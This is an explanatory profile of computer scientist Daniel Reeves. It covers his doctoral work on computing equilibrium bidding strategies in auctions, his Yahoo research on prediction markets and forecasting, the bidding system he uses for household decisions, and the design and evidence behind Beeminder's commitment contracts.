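# Daniel Reeves: from computational game theory to Beeminder and AGI Friday

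## Doctoral research at Michigan: programs that work out how to bid

Daniel Reeves is a computer scientist whose work has ranged from auction theory to public forecasting about artificial intelligence. He received a PhD in computational game theory from the University of Michigan in 2005, then worked on incentive systems as a research scientist at Yahoo. In the early 2010s he and Bethany Soule founded Beeminder, a company that charges users when they fall behind on goals they set themselves. Beeminder's *Team* page lists him as chief executive. In the 2020s he started AGI Friday, a newsletter on progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at general problem-solving and planning.

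This research uses a few ideas from game theory. In a game of incomplete information, each player's best action depends on what the others do, and each player knows something the others don't, such as what an item is worth to that player. Poker and auctions are examples. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others. Strategies form an equilibrium when each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

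Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested participants to produce it. A prediction market applies this idea to forecasting. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so anyone can read the price as a probability.

### From the rules of a market to a strategy

In *Generating Trading Agent Strategies*, Reeves (2005) set out to automate how software agents that trade in markets work out their strategies. A person facing an unfamiliar game reads the rules, thinks about what the other players want and can do, and chooses a way to play. The ideal program would likewise take a description of the market's rules and produce a strategy, preferably an equilibrium one. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates, gives the full title as *Generating Trading Agent Strategies: Analytic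 and Empirical Methods for Infinite and Large Games* and confirms the year and the adviser, Michael Paul Wellman.

Wellman was more than a supervisor. Stanford University's *Broad Area Colloquium for Artificial Intelligence* introduced him as director of Michigan's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, but by Reeves's account he also wrote code, ran experiments and proved theorems for every part of the dissertation. Reeves thanked him too for his patience with an "almost explicit goal" of making graduate school last as long as possible. (It took incentive schemes, the forerunners of Beeminder, to get the thing finished. A fellow graduate student, meanwhile, went on to become co-chief executive of the self-driving company Waymo.)

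The simplest market in the dissertation is a first-price sealed-bid auction. Two bidders each submit one bid, and the higher bidder gets the item and pays their own bid. Suppose each bidder's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and neither knows the other's. A bidder who bids their full value gains nothing by winning, since they pay exactly what the item is worth to them. Bidding less makes winning profitable but less likely.

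How far below their value a bidder should bid depends on how the rival bids. If the rival always bids half their value, the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50, so a bid of *b* wins with probability *b*/50. A bidder with value 80 who bids 40 wins 80% of the time and makes 40 on each win, for an expected payoff of 32. Bidding 30 wins 60% of the time and makes 50 on each win, for an expected payoff of 30. Bidding 50 always wins but makes only 30. For any value *v*, the expected payoff is (*v* − *b*) × *b*/50, which is highest at *b* = *v*/2. The best response to a rival who bids half their value is therefore to do the same, so it is an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their value.

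Auction theorists knew this answer long before Reeves, but they had no general program that would find it. The standard solvers of the time needed a finite list of possible moves, and this game is infinite. A value can be any number in a range and a bid can be any amount, so a strategy is a function from values to bids.

One can divide the range into steps. Reeves and Wellman (2004), in *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, tried this with Gambit, the leading solver for finite games. Gambit took 90 minutes with nine possible values and nine possible bids, and 23 hours with eleven of each. The answer was close to bidding half, but with irregularities that the true equilibrium does not have. In another test, they kept values continuous but let players bid only fixed fractions of their value, in steps of 0.05. Bidding 45% was then an equilibrium alongside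 bidding 50%, purely because of the steps.

### Computing a best response exactly

Reeves and Wellman avoided the grid by restricting the type of game. Their algorithm covers two-player games in which each player has one private number *t* (a value or a cost), takes a single action *a*, and receives a payoff at once. With *t*′ and *a*′ for the other player's number and action, the payoff has the form

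θ*t* + ρ*a* + θ′*t*′ + ρ′*a*′ + φ

where the constants can change according to where *a* + α*a*′ falls among a set of thresholds. In the first-price auction α is −1, so the comparison only asks whose bid is higher. The higher bidder gets *t* − *a* and the lower bidder gets zero. The private numbers must come from distributions that are flat, or flat in steps.

The algorithm takes the rival's strategy as a piecewise linear function, one whose graph is made of straight segments. Within a segment, the chance of winning rises linearly with one's bid, while the profit from winning falls linearly. Their product, the expected payoff, is quadratic in the bid, as in the example above, and the bid at its peak is a linear function of one's own value. The best bid must lie either at such a peak or at a boundary between segments, so the algorithm compares the expected payoff at each of these points and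 keeps the best one for every range of values. The resulting strategy is also piecewise linear.

If a rival bids only 30% of their value, they never bid above 30, so there is no point in bidding more. The best response is to bid half one's value up to a value of 60 and a flat 30 above that, which creates a kink at 60.

Because the output has the same form as the input, the algorithm can run again on its own result. One starts from some naive strategy, usually truthful bidding, computes the best response to it, then the best response to that, and so on. If a strategy comes back unchanged, it is a best response to itself and so an equilibrium. In the first-price auction this takes one round and a fraction of a second. (Against a truthful rival a bid of *b* wins with probability *b*/100 instead of *b*/50, which halves every expected payoff and leaves the peak where it was.)

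The process is not guaranteed to settle and can go round in a cycle. In a two-player game, a cycle of two strategies still gives an equilibrium, since each is a best response to the other and the players can take one each, but a longer cycle does not. The method is also limited to strategies without randomisation, and some games in the class may have no equilibrium of that kind. Reeves and Wellman left open the question of which games converge. The algorithm can always check whether a candidate found another way is an equilibrium.

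They tried it on a mixture of old games and new ones:

- In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid, the algorithm returned truthful bidding, the textbook answer.
- In a bargaining game, where a buyer and a seller submit offers and trade at the midpoint, it reached an equilibrium known since 1983 after several rounds.
- In a "vicious" second-price auction, where bidders also dislike seeing the rival do well, it found that spite pushes bids above true values. With values from 0 to 1 and a spite parameter *k*, the equilibrium bid is (*k* + *t*)/(*k* + 1).
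- In a new "shared-good" auction, for two roommates deciding who gets the better bedroom, the higher bidder takes the room and pays the other half of the winning bid. With values from 0 to 100, the equilibrium is to bid two-thirds of one's value. Someone who values the room at 90 and wins with a bid of 60 pays 30 and comes out 60 ahead.

The supply-chain game gave the most mixed result. Two producers each name a price for their part of a product, and the sale goes through only if the prices add up to no more than the customer will pay. Earlier work by Reeves's Michigan colleagues had proposed a strategy for such games. The algorithm showed that it was not an equilibrium and computed how to exploit anyone who used it. Further rounds ended in a two-strategy cycle, which gives an asymmetric equilibrium where one producer holds out for a fixed share and the other takes what is left. A symmetric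 equilibrium also exists, but the iteration did not find it. The researchers derived it by hand and used the algorithm only to confirm it.

Recovering known answers is the right first test for a solver, and the algorithm is also much faster than Gambit. But the comparison somewhat overstates the algorithm's advantage, because Gambit accepts any finite game, while the algorithm accepts only one family of two-player games in which each player makes a single bid. Most real markets fall outside that family.

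### Markets too large to solve

In *Generating Trading Agent Strategies*, a conference abstract with the dissertation's short title, Reeves (2002) had already judged one important market to be beyond full automation. In this market, agents need time slots on a shared resource, such as a factory machine, and each slot has its own ascending auction. The auctions run simultaneously and all close at once when bidding stops. A strategy must specify a bid for every slot after every possible price history.

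In *Research Statement*, Reeves describes a fallback for such markets. The researcher first writes down a small set of candidate strategies, partly by hand, then simulates the market many times with different mixtures of them to estimate what each one earns against the others. These estimates define an ordinary finite game, which a program can analyse for equilibria. The last step is to estimate how much a player could gain by leaving the equilibrium. The approach later came to be called empirical game-theoretic analysis, and *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games* applies it under that name to a supply-chain trading contest.

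An agent in the scheduling auctions risks winning only some of the slots it needs. Suppose one agent values two slots together at 8 and one alone at nothing, while a rival will pay up to 5 for either. Reeves shows that the obvious strategy, bidding on whatever looks profitable at current prices, can leave the first agent holding one useless slot at a price of 4, because completing the pair would bring the bill to 9. Buying both slots for 9 would have been better, since the agent would have lost 1 instead of 4.

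A crude remedy that works surprisingly well is to simulate the market with everyone using the obvious strategy, then have agents bid as if prices will reach at least the average final prices in the simulation. With five agents and five slots, the average payoff rose from 1.35 when everyone used the obvious strategy to 4.15 when everyone used the price prediction. Agents who used the prediction only to decide whether to bid at all still averaged 4.07, so nearly all of the gain came from staying out of auctions that were likely to end badly. Buyers gained largely at the sellers' expense, and the total value the market produced fell by about 2%.

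Reeves and his collaborators then compared 53 strategies in the same market. The best candidate used a self-confirming forecast, a predicted distribution of prices that proves correct when every agent bids based on it. Five agents choosing among 53 strategies can produce more than four million combinations, and the team simulated 4,916 of them. That was enough to establish that if everyone used the self-confirming forecast, no agent could gain by switching to any of the other 52 strategies. The method cannot rule out gains from switching to a strategy outside the set tested.

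The largest test was the Trading Agent Competition, an annual contest that Wellman's group created and first held in 2000. Eight programs act as travel agents, each buying flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets for eight imaginary clients in dozens of simultaneous auctions. To choose the 2005 version of their entry, Walverine, the Michigan team picked 40 variants. Eight players can combine these in more than 314 million ways, and one game takes about eleven minutes. *Approximate Strategic Reasoning through Hierarchical Reduction of Large Symmetric Games*, by Wellman, Reeves and colleagues, provides a shortcut in which the agents choose strategies in blocks. With two blocks of four, only 820 combinations remain.

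The team ran more than 47,000 simulated games, which illustrated why testing a strategy only against copies of itself is not enough. One variant bid half of what each hotel room was worth to it. When all eight agents did this, hotels were cheap and the average score was 4,302, the best of any variant. But when four agents switched to the previous year's strategy, they scored 4,377 and the four remaining low bidders fell to 3,907. When all eight switched, they scored 3,971. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects.

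The simulations did not identify a single best variant, so the team used them to shortlist eight and chose among those by their results in the preliminary rounds of the real tournament. Walverine officially finished third in the final, having missed two games because of a network fault. A rival, RoxyBot, malfunctioned in 22 games. In semi-official results that the organisers published without those 22 games, Walverine came first, with 4,157 points to RoxyBot's 4,067. Reeves called the outcome a "huge success". After adjustment for luck in the clients each program drew, however, the lead over RoxyBot had a p-value of 0.17, so two equally good programs would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Reeves conceded that one tournament provides little evidence of how well the method works in markets this complicated.

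Reeves planned to work on mechanism design next. Anyone choosing the rules of a market has to predict how people will behave under them, and a program that computes equilibria can help by making that prediction. It can also save participants from having to work out a strategy. In the sealed-bid auction, the organiser could ask both bidders for their true values and have the program bid half the reported value for each. A bidder with value 80 who reports 80 has an expected payoff of 32. Reporting 60 would lead to a bid of 30 and an expected payoff of 30, so the bidder gains nothing by lying.

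## Yahoo Research and Messy Matters: incentives, forecasts and everyday decisions

Reeves was working at Yahoo Research by 2007 and was still there in 2010. He belonged to its Microeconomics and Social Systems group (MESS). Expertise Finder's *R. Preston McAfee, California Institute of Technology* credits the economist Preston McAfee with founding a social-science group at Yahoo after he joined in 2007. According to *yahoo research expands team into social sciences*, the microeconomists under McAfee worked on market design, pricing, auctions and matching, with Yahoo's sources of revenue in mind. One of their questions was how to measure how complicated an auction is. Schwarz and Reiley (2010), in *Here's a project description from Yahoo! Research*, write that economists had no theory for this, even though complicated auctions take buyers time and effort, which leads some to bid timidly or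 stay away.

At Yahoo, Reeves co-wrote at least three papers on prediction markets. He and a colleague who later worked on Beeminder also built a prediction market for use inside the company.

### When it pays to mislead a market

A prediction market's price is only as informative as the trades behind it. In *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, Chen, Reeves and colleagues asked when a trader does better by hiding information or betting against it.

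They mainly studied a market that the economist Robin Hanson, one of the co-authors, had designed. It displays a probability, which any trader may change. A trader who moves it from α to β receives *b* × ln(β/α) if the event happens and *b* × ln((1 − β)/(1 − α)) if it doesn't, where *b* sets the stakes and a negative amount is a loss. A sponsor covers the market's losses. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, these can't exceed *b* × ln 2, or about $69 if *b* is $100. Someone who trades only once does best by setting the probability to what they believe.

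This changes when someone can trade twice. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and see only their own. They trade in a market on whether both coins came up heads, which opens at 25% with *b* at $100. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. If Alice has tails, she knows the answer is no and earns $28.77 by moving the probability straight to 0. She could instead pretend to have heads and move it to 50%, which costs her $40.55. If Bob also has tails, he moves it to 0 and she can't recover her loss. But if he has heads and believes her, he moves it to 100%. Alice then moves it back to 0 and, by the formula, collects an infinite sum.

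So Bob can't afford to believe her completely. In the equilibrium that Chen and colleagues found, Alice bluffs a third of the time when she has tails, and Bob, if he has heads, answers her 50% by going only to 75%. Correcting him earns Alice $138.63. Since this happens half the time, a bluff earns $28.77 on average, exactly as much as honesty. (The proof allows Alice only two opening moves, the honest one and the one that signals heads.)

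Honest trading is best when traders hold separate clues to a fact that is already settled. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009), which merged this work with parallel research at the University of Michigan, gives the example of a batch of products made from either good or bad materials. In the first month, 1% of the good products break, against 10% of the bad ones, and each customer knows only about their own. What one customer learns partly duplicates what another learns, so a trader who waits finds some of their information already in the price. The proof shows that the expected gain from trading first rather than second equals the relative entropy, which is never negative, and that a trader who misleads the market in effect gives up going first. Trading honestly at the first opportunity is therefore the only equilibrium.

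Elections are more like the coins, since each voter holds an independent piece of the result. To discourage bluffing in such cases, the researchers proposed shrinking the payoffs from later trades. They proved that the price then approaches the one that would reflect everyone's combined information.

In another design, the dynamic parimutuel market, the problem is that traders have reason to withhold information. Winners share all the money wagered, so a well-informed latecomer who buys the winning side reduces the payoff per share for those already in. Suppose the market opens at 50%, and Alice thinks the event is 80% likely but expects someone who knows the answer to trade after her. Her best move is to raise the market's probability only to 64%, the square of her belief. If her belief is between 50% and about 71%, she should not trade at all.

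These results assume that traders calculate perfectly. They show that the incentive to mislead exists, but not how often real traders act on it. Chen and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on price manipulation as mixed.

### How much better markets predict

Many studies had already found that prediction markets beat polls and experts. In *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), Sharad Goel, Reeves, the sociologist Duncan Watts and David Pennock asked by how much. Pennock had also worked on the bluffing paper. They used data from over 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films. The main market for sports was Las Vegas betting, and for films it was the Hollywood Stock Exchange, which uses play money.

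The rival models were deliberately crude. The football model starts with 58%, the share of games that home teams win, and adds half the difference between the two teams' winning percentages over their last 16 games. A home team with ten wins out of 16, facing a team with six, gets 58% plus 12.5 points, or 70.5%. The film model uses only the number of screens and the number of web searches for the film in the week before it opens. As a baseline, the researchers also gave every event the same forecast, such as a 58% chance for every home team.

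Their main measure was root mean squared error: square each miss, average the squares and take the square root. Lower is better.

| | Market | Simple model | Same forecast every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (points between the teams) | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Baseball (probability of a home win) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Films (logarithm of revenue) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.90 |

The market's error was thus 3% lower than the model's in football and 6% lower for films. The film errors mean the market's forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.9 and the model's by about 2.0. Contestants on a website called Probability Sports competed for cash prizes by forecasting football games, and the simple average of their forecasts was only 1% worse than the market. Even people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, did respectably, though they were paid three cents a forecast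 whether or not they were right. The average forecast of those who called themselves confident had an error of 0.47 on the probability scale, against 0.46 for the market.

Goel and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning whether events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, and discrimination, or how well a method separates likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who gives New York a 33% chance of rain every day is well calibrated but doesn't separate rainy days from dry ones. The best simple methods were close to the markets on both measures, though the Mechanical Turk forecasts were poorly calibrated.

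The percentages understate the gap in one respect, because much of the 13.3-point error in football is presumably luck that no method could remove. Compared with making the same forecast every time, the market reduced the error by 1.2 points and the model by 0.8, or two-thirds as much. For films, the model achieved about 97% of the market's improvement. The paper's claim that two or three parameters capture nearly all the predictive power therefore fits films better than football.

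Goel and colleagues discuss some replies from defenders of markets. If a model beats the market, traders can profit by using it until the advantage disappears, so markets should eventually catch up. Markets also react quickly. When Colin Powell scheduled a press conference, traders guessed he would withdraw, and the price of a contract on his winning the 1996 Republican nomination collapsed within minutes. And a small edge is worth a lot to someone who places thousands of bets. The researchers accept all this but doubt that a few percentage points would change a decision such as whether a company launches a product.

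They have more trouble with the objection that sports and films are unusually easy to model. They point to studies in which statistically corrected polls beat election markets. But their football model needs 16 earlier games for each team, and a one-off policy question has no such record. (For some markets sports is the right test. It made up over 90% of trades on the US exchange Kalshi in 2025, according to court figures reported by Fintech Brain Food.)

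NewsFutures, a company that ran prediction markets, argued that trading makes people respond to one another, while a poll only averages separate opinions. In a test it described in *Prediction Markets*, a discussion on the statistician Edward Tufte's website, the same several hundred people predicted award nominees with 75% accuracy by trading and 50% by polling. This gap is much bigger than the one Goel and colleagues found, but it comes from one experiment by a company with a commercial interest in prediction markets. Hanson's general answer to critics, quoted in *Who’s afraid of prediction markets?* (2018), is that they should compare markets with existing institutions instead of with perfection. This doesn't count against Goel and colleagues, because they made that comparison.

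Later work suggests that who takes part may matter more than whether they use a market or a poll. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov and colleagues (2024) found that small crowds of proven forecasters beat crowds three times the size, in both polls and markets.

### Yootles

Reeves also wanted prediction markets for his own circle. In 2006 he introduced a private currency called yootles because, as he explains in *Yootles Postmortem* (2013), US gambling laws made it hard to bet real money and many people find it repugnant to settle group decisions with cash. The currency lasted until 2009. He later called much of the plan "hopelessly naive", including his hope that good software would get normal people to think like economists.

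He still rejects the idea that money drives out kindness. The standard example is an Israeli daycare centre that began charging a small fee for late pickups. More parents came late, and they kept doing so after the fee ended. Reeves's explanation, which he credits to Aleks Jakulin, is that the parents had simply learned from the low fee that lateness didn't bother the staff much.

Reeves and Soule, who are married, kept holding the auctions after the currency ended and now run them in dollars. Soule (2013) describes the rule in *For Love and/or Money*. When two people have an equal say in a decision, both name a price at the same time. The higher bidder gets their way and pays the other person the lower bid.

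Reeves (2014), in *Living the Robot-Mediated Life*, describes a real case in which Soule had gone to the office without her keys and the two of them bid on whether he should skate over with them. He would go only if she bid more to receive the favour than he bid to avoid it. He bid $45 and she bid $8, so he stayed where he was and owed her $8. (To save bookkeeping, they pay ten times the amount with a probability of 10%, and this time he lost the draw and paid $80.) Had she bid $60, he would have brought the keys and she would have paid him $45.

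If Soule had known that Reeves would bid 45, she could have bid 44 and collected $44. But if she overshot his bid, she would have to pay $45 for a favour she valued far less. Reeves considers the system "in practice though not quite in theory, strategy-proof".

Equilibrium analysis partly supports Reeves. Suppose each person's value for getting their way is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and neither knows the other's. In equilibrium, each person bids a third of their value plus $16.67. Someone with a value of $40 bids $30, and someone with a value of $70 bids $40. The second person wins, pays the first $30 and comes out $40 ahead. Reeves's rule of thumb is to bid the number at which one is torn between winning and losing, which here is half one's value. That would produce bids of $20 and $35 and the same winner. Reeves guesses that the person who cares less would occasionally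 win in repeated auctions where both people know in advance who cares more.

Reeves and Soule use another rule for joint purchases. If Reeves bids $80 and Soule $40 for a $100 sofa, they buy it because the bids cover the price, and they split the cost in proportion to their bids, so Reeves pays $67 and Soule $33. If the bids fall short, they must wait at least a year, which discourages them from feigning indifference.

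Reeves accepts the objection that the richer person will usually win, and suggests that anyone who finds this unfair should first redistribute the money with a lump sum. One objection in *decision auctions aka how to fairly assign chores or decide*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that accepting either kind of payment lowers a person's status, which matters especially between roommates. Redistributing the money doesn't address this. Reeves concedes that the arrangement may be untenable for people who don't enjoy the game theory.

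### Messy Matters

Soule's and Reeves's accounts of the auctions appeared on Messy Matters, the blog Reeves wrote with Goel and named after the MESS group. It was running by January 2010 and still active in March 2014. By then Goel had moved to Microsoft Research and Reeves to Beeminder. Reeves mostly applied economics to everyday questions, such as when to buy insurance or how to split a restaurant bill. Goel wrote more about society, public policy and large data sets.

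Goel (2010) explained the forecasting study on the blog, in a post also called *Prediction Without Markets*. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2008 Olympics in 9.69 seconds and became famous, but hardly anyone remembers Darvis Patton, who finished eighth, 0.34 seconds behind. Goel called this fixation on rank the "Gold Medal Syndrome" and thought prediction-market enthusiasts had it too. Patton was about 3.5% slower than Bolt, which is similar to the gap between the football market and the simple model.

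In March 2010 the blog published the results of an overconfidence quiz as *Yes, You Are (Maybe) Overconfident*. The quiz had asked readers to answer ten factual questions, each with a range they were 90% sure contained the true answer. Among the 218 readers who gave usable answers, the ranges contained the true answer only 41% of the time. If their confidence had been justified, about 35% would have got all ten right, but nobody did, and 76% got five or fewer. The median upper limit for the length of the Nile was 3,000 miles, but the river is 4,132 miles long.

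The "maybe" in the title reflects doubts about what the quiz measured. Success varied by question, from 23% for the Nile to 75% for the number of countries in OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. In a follow-up on Mechanical Turk, more than half the participants recognised afterwards that too few of their ranges contained the right answer, so people may be able to learn to do better.

In one post, Reeves told readers how to collect $810 from him if he failed to publish on time.

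## Beeminder: paying money for breaking a promise to oneself

In 2005 Reeves was dragging out his dissertation, and Soule, whom he was dating, drew up what she called a Voluntary Harassment Program to make him finish. They tried all kinds of incentive schemes, and he got his PhD that year. In Quantified Self's *Toolmaker Talk* (2011), a joint interview for a website about self-tracking, Reeves traced Beeminder's roots to this experience.

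In February 2008, a friend who wanted to lose weight began emailing Reeves her weight every day. He sent back graphs that showed whether she was on course, smoothed so that random fluctuations wouldn't discourage her. Soule wanted to join in, and the two automated the process for friends and family under the name Kibotzer, a pun on "kibitzing robot". They were already making bets with each other about getting work done, so they started betting on the graphs too.

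In 2010 they decided to leave their jobs, turn the project into a start-up and rename it Beeminder. By March 2011 a friend was testing it on a new gym membership. She had worked out that she needed to go 1.8 times a week for the membership to be worth the money, and staked a large sum on doing so. The founders also bound themselves to make an average of one visible improvement to the site per day or pay a user $1,000. By December they had made about 300 improvements.

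Soule, who has a master's degree in computer science and machine learning from Columbia University, builds the software, according to Beeminder. Reeves runs the company and writes many of its blog posts.

### Why anyone would agree to a penalty

Beeminder sells commitment contracts as a remedy for akrasia, which means acting against one's own considered judgement of what is best. A commitment contract is an agreement to pay a penalty for failing to do what one said one would do.

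Suppose a workout takes $20 worth of effort and brings someone $30 worth of better health later. A week ahead, she plans to go because it would leave her $10 better off. But on the day, the effort is immediate and feels twice as big, so she weighs $40 against $30 and stays at home. If she expects this, she can agree in advance to pay $15 for skipping. Going still feels like a loss of $10, but skipping costs $15, so she goes and pays nothing. A penalty of $5 would be worse than none, because she would skip anyway and lose the $5 too.

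In standard economic models nobody would want such a contract, because people have no reason to restrict their own later choices. People do want one in models where they are more impatient about today than about the future, and know it. Reeves's dissertation was about predicting what other players will do, and someone considering such a contract has to predict what they themselves will do in a week's time.

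### The line, the pledge and the delay

A Beeminder user picks something to count, such as pages read or hours worked. The user enters the numbers by hand or connects a device or app, such as a Fitbit or an internet-connected scale, that sends them automatically. Beeminder plots the running total against a line that rises at the rate the user promised. The founders first called this line the yellow brick road and now call it the bright red line. For a goal such as drinking less coffee, the user has to stay below the line instead of above it. A user on the wrong side of the line at the deadline, midnight by default, has "derailed" and owes the company the amount pledged.

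Derailing also raises the pledge. Beeminder's *How much do I pledge on my goals?* gives the steps as $0, $5, $10, $30, $90, $270, $810, $2,430 and $7,290. On most goals, the pledge starts at $5 and climbs until it reaches a cap the user has set. In the gym example, any penalty above $10 was enough, but in practice people don't know what amount will work for them. With a steep schedule, they reach that amount quickly and lose little money on pledges too small to work.

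Early on, the mother of one of the founders signed a contract with $5,000 at stake and eventually lost it to another family member. A post on Beeminder's blog calls this a fairly positive outcome, since she had kept her weight from rising for more than two years at an average cost of $179 a month. But choosing such a large sum and checking the fine print had been stressful. Beeminder later capped pledges because it found that raising them one step beyond a highly motivating amount often made people quit.

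According to Beeminder's *What is the akrasia horizon?*, users can make a goal easier, lower their pledge or quit, but the change only takes effect after seven days. If akrasia consists of giving too much weight to the immediate, a contract only has to bind someone for the period that counts as immediate. The founders chose a week partly because of a study of online grocery shopping, in which people bought more ice cream and fewer vegetables for delivery the next day than for delivery the next week. They admit that the choice was otherwise "raw guesswork", though years of experience have since supported it.

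This delay is one of the main differences between Beeminder and stickK, an older commitment-contract site. As Soule described it in 2011, stickK required users to specify the whole contract in advance, including the stakes. Beeminder users can start by tracking what they do and adjust the promise as they go.

For example, a student who promises to write for 14 hours a week has a line that rises by two hours a day. She starts with a $5 pledge and a $30 cap, and has chosen seven days off after any derailment.

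| Days | Hours written | Her total | The line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 19 | 19 | 14 | Five hours ahead |
| 8–10 | 0 | 19 | 20 | Derails, pays $5; pledge rises to $10 |
| 11–17 | 0 | 19 | 19 | Line resets and stays flat for a week |
| 18–24 | 14 | 33 | 33 | On track; asks for a lower rate |
| 25–31 | 14 | 47 | 47 | Old rate still applies |
| 32–38 | 7 | 54 | 54 | New rate of one hour a day |

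One hour of writing on day 10 would have saved her $5. Under the rules in Beeminder's *What happens when I derail?*, she gets an email that evening and has 24 hours before the charge goes through. If she really did write and forgot to enter it, she can reply and have the company cancel the charge. If she simply didn't feel like writing, she pays. She never has to make up the missing hour, because the line moves down to her actual total. (A goal with a fixed total and end date is different: there the line gets steeper after the week off.)

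On day 24 she decides that two hours a day is too much and halves the rate, but she still has to write on day 25 or pay $10. If she derails twice more, she pays $10 and then $30. Every later derailment also costs $30 because of her cap.

### Do commitment contracts work?

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a commitment contract on 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. Staff from a local bank approached smokers in the street and assigned them to groups at random. They offered 781 smokers a savings account that paid no interest and locked up all deposits for six months. Smokers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Another 603 smokers got gruesome pictures of the effects of smoking to carry around, and the other 616 were the control group.

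Only 83 people, or 11%, signed the contract. By the end they had deposited an average of about $11, roughly a fifth of a month's income, and 66% failed to quit and lost their deposits.

After a year, the bank ran a surprise test with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending mainly on how the people who weren't tested are counted. About 9% to 15% of the control group passed, so this is an increase of more than a third. The comparison includes people who turned the offer down, so the result can't simply reflect the determination of those who signed.

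There is a puzzle in the details, though. In the largest of the three rounds of recruitment, 23.7% of the signers who took the test passed it, against 18.1% of those who had refused the contract and 13.7% of the control group. Signers were only about one in eight of the contract-group members tested, so most of the difference came from people who had no money at stake. Giné and colleagues suggest that merely knowing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible. Chance could also explain it, as the overall difference in that round was only marginally significant. Either way, the trial is better evidence for offering such contracts than for the penalty itself. (Karlan was president of stickK at the time and Zinman sat on its research advisory board, both of which the paper discloses.)

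Reeves was more impressed by a later smoking trial, *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, by Halpern, French and colleagues, and went through its numbers on Beeminder's blog in 2015. In the control group 6% quit, compared with 16% of people offered $800 for quitting and 10% of those offered a contract in which they risked $150 of their own money to win $650. The contract did worse than the reward because only 14% of people accepted it, while 90% accepted the reward. But 52% of those who risked their money quit, and Halpern and colleagues estimated that deposits worked better than rewards for the minority willing to accept either. Reeves called himself "highly biased to believe that". Even if it was wrong, he argued, anyone can arrange to risk their own money, whereas few people can find someone to pay them for reaching their goals.

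Take-up of penalty contracts is typically low. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, a 2026 paper on a related kind of contract, cites a list of 14 studies in which take-up ranged from 11% to 73% and averaged 22%.

Beeminder's users all chose to join, which makes it hard to apply these trials to them. In the Philippines, 74% of the smokers who signed a contract had predicted that they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who refused. People like the signers may do well with or without a contract. To measure Beeminder's effect, a trial would have to take people who want to join and make a random half of them wait, which neither smoking trial did. The trials also used chemical tests to check one addictive habit, whereas Beeminder often relies on its users' own reports about anything from flossing to writing a thesis. The trials suggest that penalties can help some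 willing people, but they don't show how much Beeminder helps.

According to data the company has published, almost half its pledge revenue in its early years came from charges of $5 and $10, another quarter from $30, and most of the rest from $90. Only one person had ever derailed with $810 at stake. This is what one would expect if large pledges work, but few goals ever reach $810, and those that do may have become easier along the way. Reeves wrote in 2012 that an $810 pledge had frightened him into making one of his goals "super conservative".

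Some users praise Beeminder emphatically. *In praise of Beeminder* (2016) lists things its writer accomplished with the service's help over almost four years of use. Testimonials like this come from people who kept using Beeminder, so they may not reflect the experience of those who quit.

### Objections

Forfeited deposits in the Philippine trial went to charity, but Beeminder keeps the money when a user derails, so it seems to profit from failure. Reeves has been answering this complaint since at least 2012, when he argued in *Perverse Incentives and the Paradox of Beeminder's Sting* that the charges are a fair fee for the motivation, waived for people who never needed it. In *Common Reactions To Beeminder* (2023), he added that the company couldn't have survived for over a decade if its interests conflicted with its users'.

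He makes this argument most boldly in *Derailing Is Not Failing*, a 2019 post on Beeminder's blog. He argues that people tolerate charges only in proportion to what they get out of the service, so the company earns most when pledges are just below the level that would drive users away, and that users also make the most progress at that level. He writes that "Beeminder's objective is to maximize your derailments", at the highest price each user can bear. Beeminder's *Derailing It Is Nailing It* gives the example of someone who is sure to walk 2,000 steps a day. They could promise 2,000 and never pay. If they promise 5,000, they will sometimes pay $10 or $30 but walk much more.

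This is a good answer for users who respond to the charges, but it doesn't cover those who pay and change nothing. The company's survival doesn't show how many of them there are, since gyms also survive on members who don't turn up. Reeves concedes that some users let charges pile up without doing more than they would have done anyway. He says this is rare and usually due to depression, and that Beeminder has a cut-off to limit the damage. He also added a note to the post saying that much of the users' discussion of it seemed to contradict his thesis, and that he had found the discussion eye-opening.

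The fee argument leads to the "paradox" in the title of the 2012 post. If users feel that Beeminder has earned its money, paying hurts less and so motivates them less. Reeves's solution was to raise the amount at risk quickly to "obscene" levels. In a 2016 update he reported that for a year and a half he had kept $810 at risk on his goal of working on Beeminder, and that it had worked very well.

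A more obvious weakness is that users can lie. In replies collected on Beeminder's blog in 2013, the founders argued that people who like data don't want a false graph, and that anyone inclined to cheat would never have joined. They added that users can show their graphs to friends or connect a device that reports for them. Beeminder's *Can't you just lie about your data?* now also describes No-Excuses Mode, which stops users from editing automatic data or contesting a charge. Reeves's favourite reply, apart from automatic data, is that a user who lies once learns that they can escape, so the threat of a charge won't work next time.

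That does harm the liar, but only later, and people with akrasia are bad at weighing future harm. The automatic data are more convincing. Reeves also knows that lying can inflate success rates, and he has complained about competitors who boast that 80% of people with money at risk succeed, when some of them may have cheated.

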